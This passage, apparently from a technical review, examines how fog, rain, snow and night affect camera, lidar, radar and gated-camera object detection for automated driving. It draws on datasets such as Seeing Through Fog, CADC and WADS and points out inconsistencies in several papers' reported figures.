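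At night, a lower threshold helped far less. With a threshold set on BDD100K's clear days to miss at most 20 percent of objects, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night, a relative drop in recall of 10 to 20 percent. The camera and country stay the same, so a change of dataset can't explain the loss. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back within 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on.

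Across the tested conditions, 11 to 18 percent of objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.1 percent, so no threshold could recover them. Taylor and colleagues assigned penalties to missed objects and false alarms, and found that the total penalty with a separate threshold for each weather condition was within 3 percent of the total with a single threshold. Becker and colleagues had also found almost no benefit from a separate threshold for clear nights. Lowering the threshold raises recall but adds false alarms, so improving both requires a better detector.

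A change of dataset can cause far more misses than these. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, who trained a Faster R-CNN variant on another driving dataset, nuImages, and tested it on BDD100K images in mixed weather. It missed 58 percent of the objects, even though a box needed only 10 percent overlap with an object to count as a detection. Only 13 percent of its boxes were false alarms. The change of dataset probably also caused some of the misses in the ACDC test.

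### Why segmentation ranks the conditions differently

The segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes in 2021 all did best on ACDC in rain. Mahin and colleagues' detectors all did best in fog, and did about as badly in rain as in snow, or worse. Night was the worst condition for both tasks.

Much of a segmentation score comes from classes such as buildings, terrain and sky, which don't affect the score of a car or pedestrian detector. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv3+ had an IoU for buildings of 82 percent in rain and 62 percent in fog, where pale walls blend into the sky. Its IoU for terrain, which includes grass and soil, was 44 percent in fog and 4 percent in snow, which covers the ground. At night, its IoU for sky was 7 percent.

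But the choice of classes is only part of the explanation. For cars alone, the same network scored 85 percent in rain, 83 percent in snow and 69 percent in fog, while YOLO11m's AP50 was 78 in rain, 84 in snow and 83 in fog.

Detection scored at a 50 percent overlap doesn't require boxes to match outlines closely. If fog makes the roof of a car fade into the background and the box covers only the lower 70 percent of the car, it still counts as a full hit, whereas a segmentation network that labels the same 70 percent gets an IoU of 70 percent for that car. A general loss of contrast can also make a segmentation network label a car pixel as building if the building score becomes slightly higher, but a detector's AP doesn't change as long as its detections of real cars still rank above false ones.

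Object size, by contrast, should make fog lower detection scores more than segmentation scores, because the distant cars that fog hides first hardly affect IoU but each count as a whole object in detection. That apparently didn't happen here, perhaps because ACDC's foggy roads are emptier or because annotators couldn't see the most distant objects either.

The training data and the age of the models also matter, so the task alone can't explain the difference in ranking between the 2021 segmentation networks and these detectors. The detectors were trained on BDD100K, which has footage from many cameras and drivers, and the segmentation networks were trained on Cityscapes. The much newer DINOv2 was also trained for segmentation on Cityscapes, yet it did best in fog.

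## Seeing Through Fog: several sensors on the road and in a fog chamber

The tests on ACDC, BDD100K and DAWN used cameras alone. Many automated cars also carry lidar and radar, and bad weather doesn't affect these sensors equally, so one of them may still detect a car that another misses. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) present a dataset for studying this. They drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe with five kinds of sensor running together and labelled about 100,000 objects. They also recorded in a fog chamber, a closed hall where the operator sets and measures the fog's density.

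### The sensors

Bijelic and colleagues drove through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried:

- two colour cameras side by side, which record ordinary images of 1920 by 1024 pixels
- two lidars on the roof, with 64 and 32 scanning lines and a range of 100 to 120 m in clear air
- a radar, whose radio waves hardly scatter in fog but which returns at most 100 points and little detail
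- a gated camera, which fires a flash of near-infrared laser light and opens its shutter after a set delay, so that it misses most of the light that nearby fog scatters back
- a far-infrared camera, which records the heat that people, engines and other warm objects give off.

The main detection experiment uses all of these except the far-infrared camera.

### How the team labelled weather and objects

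The sensors recorded 1.4 million frames at ten per second, and people labelled the weather in every hundredth frame. They counted fog as light when visibility was below 1 km and as dense below 100 m. If snow or rain fell during fog, they put the frame in the snow or rain group.

The car's weather station recorded temperature, wind and humidity but not visibility, so the annotators judged the fog by eye. Light fog covers a wide range, since the attenuation coefficient β is ten times higher at a visibility of 100 m than at 1 km. Real datasets typically lack visibility measurements, so *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) tests on synthetic fog.

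Weather labels can also hide how much a sensor is affected. *RAF* (2026), a study of sensor fusion, regrouped the 58 recordings in K-Radar, another bad-weather dataset, by how much the camera could see. Snow, rain or fog hid every object in the image in 9 recordings and only part of the scene in 28. The original labels, such as fog or heavy snow, don't separate these cases.

Dense fog is so rare that Bijelic and colleagues had to search their recordings for it. They cite estimates that thick fog occurs in 0.01 percent of typical driving in North America, and that even in foggy regions visibility drops below 50 m at most 15 times a year. According to their supplement, they began with 17,799 evenly spaced frames, found too much good weather in them, and added thousands of frames sampled once per second from bad-weather recordings. The final 12,000 frames include about 5,500 in clear weather,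 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain.

The team also discarded frames with little of interest and frames in which a sensor had failed, sometimes because snow or dirt covered it. This makes the dataset more useful for comparing detectors, but its scores don't measure how they perform when a sensor is covered, which is one of the worst winter problems for a car's sensors.

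Annotators first drew 3D boxes around objects in the combined lidar and radar points, up to 80 m away. They then checked the boxes against the colour image and added 2D boxes for visible objects that had too few points, provided they were at least 30 pixels tall. They also labelled the gated images, which can show cars that fog hides from an ordinary camera. The extra sensors gave them more help in fog than BDD100K's annotators had, but a car that no sensor recorded would still have no label.

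The labels cover 47,967 cars, 36,382 pedestrians, 4,466 trucks and 2,256 cyclists. Another 8,396 "don't care" labels bring the total close to 100,000. Princeton Computational Imaging, which hosts the dataset's code, describes fallback classes for objects that annotators couldn't identify. They labeled a vehicle of uncertain type "vehicle" and an object that could be either a vehicle or a pedestrian "obstacle".

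The dense-fog frames contain only 1,841 labeled cars, 700 pedestrians and 47 cyclists. That is about 1.8 cars per frame, compared with about 5.2 in clear weather. Some foggy roads were probably emptier, and on others fog may have hidden cars from the annotators.

### Clear-weather training and bad-weather tests

Bijelic and colleagues trained detectors only on clear-weather frames and tested them on recordings from other places. The clear-weather frames include night scenes, unlike the normal-condition frames in ACDC. The single-sensor detectors all use SSD, which predicts boxes in one pass over the data, so their results differ mainly because of the sensors.

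Each cell gives the AP for cars at KITTI's easy, moderate and hard levels, under KITTI's rules, which normally require a box overlap of 70 percent. The easy level covers large, unobstructed cars, and the hard level also includes small and largely hidden ones.

| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 85.4 / 75.8 / 67.8 | 87.8 / 78.5 / 70.4 | 87.9 / 78.3 / 75.0 | 84.3 / 74.4 / 67.0 |
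| Gated camera | 77.1 / 62.0 / 58.3 | 80.7 / 69.6 / 61.8 | 75.2 / 66.8 / 61.7 | 77.3 / 61.3 / 57.2 |
| Lidar | 73.5 / 57.3 / 54.6 | 68.4 / 54.8 / 51.9 | 29.0 / 25.2 / 24.6 | 67.5 / 52.3 / 46.8 |
| Radar | 10.3 / 8.5 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 13.2 / 12.7 | 16.3 / 13.6 / 13.0 | 12.9 / 11.0 / 10.4 |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 89.8 / 85.6 / 79.5 | 90.5 / 88.0 / 84.9 | 87.7 / 81.5 / 76.7 | 89.0 / 83.7 / 77.9 |

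In dense fog, lidar-only detection loses 44.5 points on easy cars and 30.1 on hard ones, relative drops of 61 and 55 percent. (The paper's text gives the loss as 45.38 points, which doesn't match its table.) Lidar loses only 3 to 5 points in light fog and 5 to 8 in snow or rain.

The camera's scores barely fall in snow or rain, and they rise in dense fog, by 7.2 points for cars in the hard category. Bijelic and colleagues attribute such rises to easier scenes. Traffic may be lighter in bad weather and vehicles may keep farther apart, so fewer cars hide one another.

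The radar scores support this explanation. Fog hardly affects radar, yet the radar-only detector's moderate score rises from 8.5 to 13.6 in dense fog, which the team attributes to simpler scenes. The radar detector is too poor for its gain to be used to correct the camera's scores, but the gain shows that the foggy test set is easier.

Fog also seemed not to harm Mahin and colleagues' detectors on ACDC, but there the camera and country had changed along with the weather. In Seeing Through Fog, the camera is the same in every group, and dense fog still appears harmless. Recording all the weather with one car evidently doesn't isolate the weather's effect if the traffic changes with it.

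Retraining the camera detector's features with unlabelled bad-weather images didn't help either. This adaptation method, ADDA, scored 74.4 on hard cars in dense fog, slightly below the unadapted detector's 75.0, even though its training images came from the validation set.

The scores count every car in the colour camera's view, which is about 40 degrees wide. The gated camera covers only 31 degrees and the radar's view is also narrower, so both have lower scores than they would if only cars within their own view were counted.

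### Weighting sensors by entropy

A fusion network trained in clear weather learns that camera and lidar data usually agree. In dense fog they don't, because lidar returns false points from the droplets and misses real objects. Bijelic and colleagues wanted a network that relies less on a sensor whose data have deteriorated, without training it on fog.

They used entropy, a measure of how varied the values in a set of data are. The network projects the lidar, radar and gated data into the colour camera's view and calculates the entropy of each sensor's image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

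ρ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the patch's pixels with value i, where i runs from 0 to 255. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, a patch split evenly between two values has an entropy of 1, and one split evenly among four has an entropy of 2. Missing lidar and radar points count as zeros, so an area without returns also has an entropy of 0.

Each sensor has its own branch of the network, and the branches exchange information at several stages. At each exchange, the network joins the features from all four branches and converts the entropy maps into weights between 0 and 1. It multiplies the features by these weights and passes on the result together with the entropy maps. For example, if the camera and lidar features at some position both equal 2 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the network passes on 1.8 from the camera and 0.2 from the lidar.

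During training, the team randomly switched off sensors and set their entropy to zero, so the network could learn to ignore low-entropy inputs. The clear-weather frames also include night scenes, in which the colour camera performs worse but the lidar still works.

But entropy measures variety rather than accuracy. False lidar points in fog can raise it in a patch that should be empty, and noise can raise it in a dark image. In camera measurements from an indoor test hall, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* found that daytime fog blurred the images but gave them the highest contrast of any condition, because it spread the brightness values over a wider range. Entropy depends on the same distribution of values, so it might also have risen in that fog.

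### How much fusion gains

Bijelic and colleagues claim that their network beats earlier fusion methods by more than 8 points of AP in hard scenes, whatever the weather. Their own table confirms this. The smallest lead is 8.2 points, over Frustum PointNet in dense fog. But the gain looks different against other comparisons. These are the network's leads on hard cars, in points:

| Compared with | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
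|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOD-FPN, camera and lidar | 27.8 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 27.3 |
| Frustum PointNet, camera and lidar | 11.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| Same network without entropy | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Colour camera alone | 11.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

In dense fog, the network with four sensors and entropy weighting scores only 1.7 points higher than a single colour camera, and on easy cars it scores 0.2 points lower. Both earlier fusion methods score below the camera alone, so the network's 8-point lead over earlier fusion comes mostly from avoiding the harm that lidar does to those methods. In clear weather, light fog, and snow or rain, the network beats the camera by more than 10 points on hard cars.

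A lead of 1.7 points is also uncertain. Even if the test covered all 1,841 cars in dense fog and they were independent, a recall of 75 percent would be uncertain by 2 points either way. The cars aren't independent, because many frames come from the same drives and may be only a second apart. The difference between the scores is somewhat more certain than either score, because both detectors were tested on the same images.

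The entropy weighting doesn't fully protect the network from bad lidar data. In the supplement, Bijelic and colleagues removed one sensor at a time. Without lidar, the network scored 3.8 points higher on easy cars in dense fog and 6.3 higher on hard ones, assuming the percentages they report are points of AP. In clear weather, removing lidar lowered the score on hard cars by 2.0 points. The gated camera was the most useful addition in dense fog, where removing it lowered the score on hard cars by 8.7 points.

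Removing the radar lowered the score on hard cars in dense fog by 3.0 points. This fits a later result from *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several fog densities, where adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every density. However, the simulation doesn't degrade the radar data in fog, so part of radar's measured advantage is built in.

Van Kempen, Stegmaier and colleagues (2024) later used the dataset to improve lidar detection in *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time*. They combined features from two successive scans, since an object that fog or snow hides in one scan may appear in the next. During training they randomly skipped frames so that the network would not depend on a fixed interval between scans. This raised mAP from 56.7 to 59.0 at 50 percent overlap and from 11.2 to 14.1 at 75 percent.

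The gain at the looser threshold is small for a test of only 281 frames, and van Kempen and colleagues don't separate the scores by weather. They trained their detector on all the conditions, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the clear-weather-only test. Without the random skipping, the same network made no correct detections, which suggests that combining scans is unreliable when the interval between them varies.

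### Lidar range in a fog chamber

A fog chamber lets researchers change the fog while keeping the traffic constant, which they can't do on the road. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four lidars in a chamber that the research centre CEREMA runs in Clermont-Ferrand, France. An instrument continuously measures how much light crosses the chamber, and the operators adjust the fog to reach a chosen visibility.

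The team set up a car, a tyre, traffic signs and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child. To measure range, a person moved panels measuring 50 cm by 50 cm away from the sensors, holding them on a pole so that the lidar could distinguish the panel from the person. The range was the distance at which the lidar returned its last point from the panel.

When visibility was below 40 m, none of the lidars detected a panel 25 m away, even the brightest one, which reflects 90 percent of the light. The two Velodyne models are specified to detect a target of 80 percent reflectivity at 120 m in clear air. Three of the four lidars had ranges within half a metre of one another, and the oldest had a shorter range. The panels became wet in the fog and may have reflected more strongly than dry ones, so the measured ranges are upper limits.

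Bijelic and colleagues later fitted a formula to such measurements for the Seeing Through Fog dataset:

d_max = ln((L + g)/n) / (2β)

L is the strength of the echo in clear air on a scale from 0 to 1, g is the sensor's gain and n is the weakest signal it can distinguish from noise. The 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. For the newer Velodyne lidar, g is 0.45 and n is 0.04.

If L is 0.9 for the brightest panel, the logarithm is 3.5. Since β is about 3 divided by the visibility, the range is 0.59 times the visibility. That is 23 m at a visibility of 40 m, which agrees with the chamber result. For a dark surface (L = 0.05), the range is 0.42 times the visibility, or 17 m. A dark car therefore disappears from the lidar well before a driver would lose sight of it.

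Bijelic and colleagues validated this lidar model only in dense fog, with visibility of up to 50 m, so its predictions for thinner fog are less certain.

Changing the lidar's settings helped only a little. More laser power extended the range, but in bad conditions the automatic control set the power to level 5 of 7 on average. The team suspects that strong echoes from nearby fog made the control reduce it. Recording several echoes and adjusting the noise threshold added a few metres.

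Many of the missing objects are lost when the lidar converts the returning light into points. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, recorded the full signal before this step, using a fog machine in an outdoor car park with vehicles 10 to 20 m away. Ordinary lidars report only the two or three strongest peaks in the signal. In the hardest condition, where fog weakened the vehicles' echoes to less than 40 percent of their clear-air strength, the three strongest peaks included the vehicle's echo in only 34.9 percent of the laser directions that should have hit it, and the two strongest included it in 25.5 percent. A detector that receives only those peaks can't recover the missing echoes, although it may still recognize a vehicle from the remaining points.

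### Cameras in a fog chamber

Seeing Through Fog used a fog chamber to record road scenes as well as to measure range. The team staged six scenes with different combinations of pedestrians, a cyclist and an oncoming car, and repeated them under eight kinds of lighting and at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 m. They selected 1,500 of the 35,000 frames for labelling. The annotators drew only 2D boxes in the colour and gated images, because the lidar data were too poor for 3D boxes.

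Bijelic and colleagues calculated entropy from these recordings. As the fog thickened, the entropy of the colour camera and lidar data fell, while the gated camera and radar were much less affected. These changes in entropy don't directly show how many cars or pedestrians a detector would miss.

*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) gives more detailed evidence of the same kind. It compared a standard camera with a gated one at visibilities from 10 to 60 m, using panels that reflect 5, 50 and 90 percent of the light, lit by the test car's high beams. In the standard camera's images, denser fog darkened the bright panel, brightened the dark one and left the middle one almost unchanged, which reduced the contrast a detector needs to find outlines.

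At a visibility of 30 to 40 m, the standard camera showed little except reflective objects such as a construction sign. The gated camera still showed mannequins at the far end of the hall. Its shutter opened after a delay of 90 nanoseconds, the time light needs to travel 13.5 m and back, which excluded most of the glare from nearby fog.

An oncoming car's high beams made the standard camera's image worse even in thinner fog. At a visibility of 50 to 60 m, the scattered light hid everything close to the car. Visibility distance alone therefore can't predict what a camera will show at night.

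*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* tested detection directly, in a hall at Ingolstadt, Germany. A white car drove towards the sensors from 20 m away while a YOLOv5 detector, trained on BDD100K, processed the camera images. The study recorded the detector's confidence at each distance in dry air, in light and heavy rain, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 m. In daytime fog, confidence approached its dry-weather level only when the car was close. In the dark, confidence was far lower in all conditions and the detector often missed the car, even though nearly half of its training images were taken at night. The dark tests were harder than ordinary night driving with headlamps, because no lamp lit the car from the camera's side.

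The hall's positioning system recorded where the car was even when the fog hid it, so the test avoids the missing labels that affect road datasets. But the study used only one fog density, so it can't show how detection changes as visibility falls.

Studies with artificial fog can vary the density freely. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), the mAP of object detectors on KITTI images fell roughly linearly as rendered fog reduced visibility. Finding out whether mAP falls the same way in real fog would require a test like the one at Ingolstadt, run at several densities.

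### Comparing the chamber with the road

In a fog chamber, researchers can repeat one scene at known visibilities with everything else held constant, so they can attribute a change in the data to the fog. But the chamber at Clermont-Ferrand is only 30 m long and 5.5 m wide. A car at 50 km/h would cover that length in about two seconds, and highway driving requires a much longer view.

Denser fog can partly make up for the short distances in a fog chamber. In the fog equation, the loss of contrast depends on distance divided by visibility, so a car 20 m away when visibility is 8 m loses as much contrast as one 125 m away when visibility is 50 m. But the nearer car appears about six times taller in the image, which makes it easier to detect.

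Artificial fog also has a limited range of droplet sizes. The chamber at Clermont-Ferrand offers two types of fog, with mean droplet diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres. At a visibility of about 13 m, all four lidars did worse with the smaller droplets, but in thinner fog they did as well or better with them. Simulations in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) also indicate that droplet size affects lidar detection, so two fogs with the same visibility may not be equally difficult.

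Natural fog is less even than chamber fog. In Seeing Through Fog's road recordings, lidar points wobble as patches of fog drift past. Ikeda and colleagues placed their fog between the sensor and the vehicles because a patch of natural fog can hide part of a car while the rest of the scene stays clear. Road fog also often comes with snowfall or a dirty windshield.

For lidar, the fog-chamber and road results agree well. At a visibility of 100 m, the limit of dense fog in the road labels, the fitted formula gives a range of 42 m for dark surfaces and 59 m for bright ones. At 50 m visibility, both ranges are halved. Many of the labelled cars, which can be up to 80 m away, would therefore be out of range in dense fog, and lidar-only AP does fall by more than half. In light fog, most of the labelled area is within the range given by the formula, and AP falls only slightly.

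Fog in the chamber removes most of the contrast from a camera image, yet camera-only AP on the road is higher in dense fog than in clear weather. This is partly because the road fog was often thinner than the chamber fog. When visibility is 80 m, about a third of the light from a car 30 m away reaches the camera, compared with about a tenth when visibility is 40 m. The lighter traffic and any missing labels also raise the road score.

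The road scores also cover only cars, which usually have their lamps on in fog. Pedestrians have no lamps, and in the chamber the mannequins disappeared from the standard camera's images while the reflective sign was still visible. The dataset includes 700 labeled pedestrians in dense fog, so running the same test on them would show whether the camera's apparent resistance to fog extends beyond cars.

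## The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset and lidar in falling snow

On the Seeing Through Fog dataset, lidar-only detection of cars lost just 5 to 8 points of AP in snow or rain. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) reports that snowfall in that dataset was lighter than in two North American ones, the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) and the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS). CADC has boxes around objects and a snowfall grade for every drive. WADS is smaller but has a label for every lidar point, including those from snowflakes.

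### Winter drives around Waterloo

Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, describe 75 drives in the Region of Waterloo, Ontario, over three days in March 2018 and February 2019. Their car carried eight cameras, which together covered the full circle around it, and one lidar, a Velodyne VLP-32C with 32 beams. (Some later papers give a different date or lidar model.)

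The annotation company Scale AI drew 3D boxes in 7,000 lidar frames, each with eight camera images. Each labelled drive lasts 15 to 30 seconds, with a frame every 0.3 seconds. The frames contain about 282,000 car boxes and 63,000 pedestrian boxes, counting an object again in every frame where it appears. More than two thirds of the car boxes mark parked cars.

The team graded snowfall using the lidar data. They took the points within 4 m of the lidar to the front, back and sides, ran a filter that removes isolated points, and counted each point it removed as a return from a snowflake. They called 25 to 249 of these points light snowfall, 250 to 499 medium, 500 to 749 heavy and 750 to 1,500 extreme. They also recorded whether snow covered the road, which it did in 57 of the 75 drives.

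This is more informative than BDD100K's single "snowy" tag, but the count depends on the lidar and the filter as well as the weather, and it doesn't translate into centimetres of snow per hour.

### How snow changes a lidar scan

Snowflakes close to the car cause most of the false points. Kurup and Bos (*DSOR*, 2021) explain that a flake is often narrower than the laser beam but can still scatter back enough light for the lidar to register a solid object. The beam widens with distance, so a distant flake intercepts a smaller share of each pulse, and its echo spreads more on the way back. If the beam's width grows in proportion to distance, the lidar receives about a sixteenth as much light from a flake at 20 m as from the same flake at 10 m. A wall fills the beam at both distances, so its echo falls only to about a quarter. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (*LiSnowNet*, 2022) observed that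 snow returns lie mainly within 25 m and almost always have an intensity near zero.

Flakes also block or weaken the echoes from objects behind them. Kurup and Bos show a scan from Hancock, Michigan, taken while snow fell at 1.5 cm an hour. A program that detects objects by grouping neighbouring points missed two oncoming vehicles because of clutter from the flakes.

Settled snow changes the surfaces that the lidar measures. Traffic and ploughs pile it up beside the road, and Kurup and Bos note that these banks can change enough within a day to confuse software that relies on fixed features. Snow on a car makes the car bigger. Glossy paint can reflect a slanting pulse away like a mirror, but snow covering the paint scatters some of the light back to the sensor. Settled snow can therefore make a car easier for a lidar to detect, although falling snow makes it harder.

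### Filtering out the flakes

A density filter removes isolated points, because a flake in the air usually has no close neighbours, while points on a solid surface do. But points on a surface spread out with distance. The CADC lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally, so neighbouring points on a surface facing it are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 17 cm apart at 50 m. A fixed limit on spacing strict enough to remove nearby flakes would also remove points on distant cars.

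The filter that Pitropov and colleagues used, Dynamic Radius Outlier Removal (DROR), searches for neighbours within a radius that grows with distance and removes points that have too few. Kurup and Bos's own filter, Dynamic Statistical Outlier Removal (DSOR), instead calculates each point's average distance to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole scan, it sets a limit that rises with the point's distance d from the lidar:

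T(d) = (μ + s·σ) · r · d

The constants s and r control how strict the filter is. It keeps a point if the average distance to its neighbours is below T(d).

Suppose μ + s·σ is 0.5 m and r is 0.05 per metre. The limit on a point's average distance to its neighbours is then 0.25 m at a range of 10 m and 1 m at 40 m. If that average is 0.4 m, the filter removes a snowflake at 10 m but keeps a point on a car at 40 m.

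Filtering out snow can't recover the points that the lidar lost behind the flakes. It can also remove real objects, and researchers can't use CADC to measure how often that happens because nobody has labelled its snow points.

### WADS and the cost of removing snow

The point labels in WADS, which Kurup and Bos introduced in 2021, make it possible to count those mistakes. The recordings come from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where the Keweenaw area gets more than 5 m of snow in an average year. The dataset has 1,828 scans from a 64-beam lidar, labelled with 22 classes that include falling snow and accumulated snow. Kurup and Bos report 3.6 billion labelled points, but that is probably ten times too high, since 1,828 scans of about 200,000 points each come to 366 million.

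A snow filter's recall is the share of snow points that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed points that are snow. Over 100 scans, DSOR had a recall of 95.6 percent and a precision of 65.1 percent, compared with 91.9 and 71.5 percent for DROR. About a third of the points that DSOR removed were not snow. Beyond 20 m, these included points from treetops, poles and power lines, which return few points even in clear air.

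Park and Shim (2026), in *LIORNet*, trained a neural network to remove snow without using human labels. Simple rules produce its training labels. A point with a weak echo starts as snow, but the rules reclassify it as an object if its reflectivity isn't zero, if it lies on the edge of a structure or if it has many close neighbours. Park and Shim compared the network, LIORNet, with four other filters on WADS:

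| Filter | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Time per scan (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | 76.4 | 74.5 | 3,505 |
| LIOR, fixed intensity limit | 82.7 | 90.8 | 208 |
| D-LIOR, adaptive intensity limit | 91.8 | 87.5 | 116 |
| LiSnowNet, neural network | 95.1 | 84.2 | 5 |
| LIORNet | 67.2 | 92.0 | 23 |

LIORNet has the highest recall and the lowest precision, though the paper's conclusion reverses the two. It ranks first only on a combined score that weights recall much more heavily than precision, with 91.3 to LIOR's 90.5. When precision and recall count equally, LIORNet scores 77.7 and D-LIOR scores 89.6.

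Park and Shim defend the heavier weight on recall by arguing that snow makes up a small part of a scan and that LIORNet preserves the important structures. But suppose a scan has 10,000 snow points. At the precision and recall in the table, LIORNet removes 9,200 of them along with about 4,500 points from real surfaces. LiSnowNet removes 8,420 snow points and only about 430 others. LIORNet therefore removes 780 more snow points, but also about 4,000 more real ones. Its last step restores points more than 20 m away, so the lost points should mostly be close to the car. Precision doesn't measure whether they belong to walls or pedestrians, which matters more than how many there are.

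Scores for the same filter also vary too much to compare across papers. DROR's recall on WADS is 74.5 percent in Park and Shim's test, 91.9 percent in Kurup and Bos's and 95.1 percent in the LiSnowNet paper. Differences in settings and choice of scans are likely reasons.

Park and Shim could compare the filters on CADC only by eye. LIOR, which uses a fixed intensity limit, had worked well on WADS but deleted valid points on CADC.

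### Detection in light and heavy snow

Many detection scores on CADC combine all snowfall levels. Van Kempen and colleagues, who combined successive lidar scans on Seeing Through Fog, also trained their detector on 6,249 CADC frames and tested it on 649. The version that scored best at 50 percent overlap used a memory module to carry features from one scan to the next. It raised mAP from 64.1 to 68.0 at that overlap and from 31.3 to 34.0 at 75 percent.

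Directly merging the points of two scans lowered mAP at 50 percent overlap to 51.3. The merge didn't correct for the car's movement between scans, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 4 m between labelled frames. The memory module also increased processing time from 0.09 to 0.16 seconds per input, which is longer than the 0.1 seconds between the lidar's scans.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) separated the results by snowfall and found that detection improved as snow got heavier. They tested five lidar detectors on CADC and on WADS-3D, a version of WADS to which they added boxes around 30,104 cars. For WADS-3D, the detectors had trained only on KITTI's clear-weather data. For CADC, whose lidar has fewer beams than KITTI's, Yang and Bos trained them further on half of the frames with the snow filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snow left in. They grouped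 the frames by number of snow points, with about the same number of cars in each group.

AP rose with snowfall for all five detectors on both datasets, though less steadily on CADC. The detectors improved mainly by finding more of the cars rather than by raising fewer false alarms.

Removing the snow points from WADS-3D raised AP by an average of 6.7 points, so the falling snow itself didn't help detection. After the removal, AP still rose from the light-snow groups to the heavy-snow ones. Filtering made almost no difference on CADC. CADC has at most 4,447 snow points in the forward view, compared with 19,386 in WADS-3D, and its detectors had been trained on data from the same lidar and roads.

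Yang and Bos found that cars in the heavy-snow groups had more lidar points on them. The correlation between a group's snowfall and its average number of points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. They suspect that snow on the cars is the cause, citing their own controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles, in which snow increased both the number of points and the strength of the echoes. This is plausible because CADC contains many parked cars, and snow stays on a car while it is parked.

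But this explanation is uncertain, because the groups may also differ in streets and traffic. CADC covers only three days, so a few drives could supply most of its heaviest snow. If those drives passed rows of parked cars at close range, each car would have more points even with no snow on it. On WADS-3D, Yang and Bos found no significant link between snowfall and distance to the cars, but their reported p-value implies only ten groups, too few to rule out a substantial link. For CADC, they report how snowfall correlates with point count and echo strength, but not with distance.

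They also trained a statistical model to predict whether a detector would find a given car. The most important factors were point count on CADC and both point count and distance on WADS-3D, while snowfall hardly mattered on either dataset. This understates the harm from falling snow. If flakes block half of the pulses that would have hit a car and the detector then misses it, the model attributes the miss to the low point count.

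An earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which Yang and Bos cite, reported that vehicle detection fell by up to 50 percent in heavy snow. The study pooled CADC, WADS and two other datasets recorded with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the drop. Simulations that add airborne flakes but no snow on cars and roads usually show detection worsening steadily as snowfall increases. That omission may be why their results differ from Yang and Bos's.

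### Adding clear-weather drives

Neither CADC nor WADS includes drives on the same roads in clear weather, so neither can be used alone to measure how much snow reduces performance. The same is true of Snowy Scenes, a newer dataset recorded entirely in snowy conditions in Finland, according to *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026). Comparing light with heavy snowfall is a poor substitute, since even the light-snow drives may have snow on the road and parked cars.

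Tang and colleagues partly solved this for CADC in 2025. They had more than 400 unused clear-weather recordings that the same car had made around Waterloo on four days in 2018. For each of CADC's snowy sequences (74 by their count), they looked for a clear drive that covered as much of the same road as possible, preferably in the same lane and direction. The combined dataset is called CADC+.

They found no close match for 21 of the sequences, and for 15 of these they chose a similar place instead, such as a different parking lot. Traffic is similar overall, with 89,800 labelled cars in the snowy half of their comparison and 82,200 in the clear half. Matching the sequences removes much of the difference in streets and traffic that makes Yang and Bos's snowfall groups hard to interpret.

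Labelling every clear frame would have cost too much. The team labelled all the clear validation sequences but only every tenth frame of the training sequences, and a detector trained on the labelled frames supplied boxes for the rest. They first tested this method on CADC's snowy data. Their detector, VoxelNeXt, scored 70.2 AP on cars when it trained on all the human labels, 67.4 with a tenth of them and 70.8 with a tenth plus the machine-made boxes. (These scores are for the easier of the two difficulty levels used by the Waymo Open benchmark.)

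Tang and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that snow harms detection both by adding noise that more training can't remove and by making scenes differ from the detector's training data, which training on snowy data can partly correct. The clear drives also took place in winter, so some may have snow on the ground. If so, comparing them with the snowy drives would mostly measure the effect of falling snow and understate the difference between a snowstorm and a dry summer road.

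## Whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict scores on ACDC

Real tests in bad weather are expensive because people have to record and label the images, while a short program can add noise, blur or artificial snow to every labelled Cityscapes image. If scores on these altered images rank models in the same order as scores on real images of fog, rain, snow and night, developers could use the altered images to choose a few models and run the real tests only on those.

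Researchers first studied this question in image classification, where a network assigns one label to a whole photograph. Two studies in that field seem to contradict each other, for a reason that also matters for driving.

### Two answers from image classification

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones. They first had to define robustness, because a model can do well on a harder test just by being more accurate overall. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the standard test to 75 percent on a harder one, while another's falls from 90 to 76. The second model scores slightly higher on the harder test, but its accuracy drops almost three times as much.

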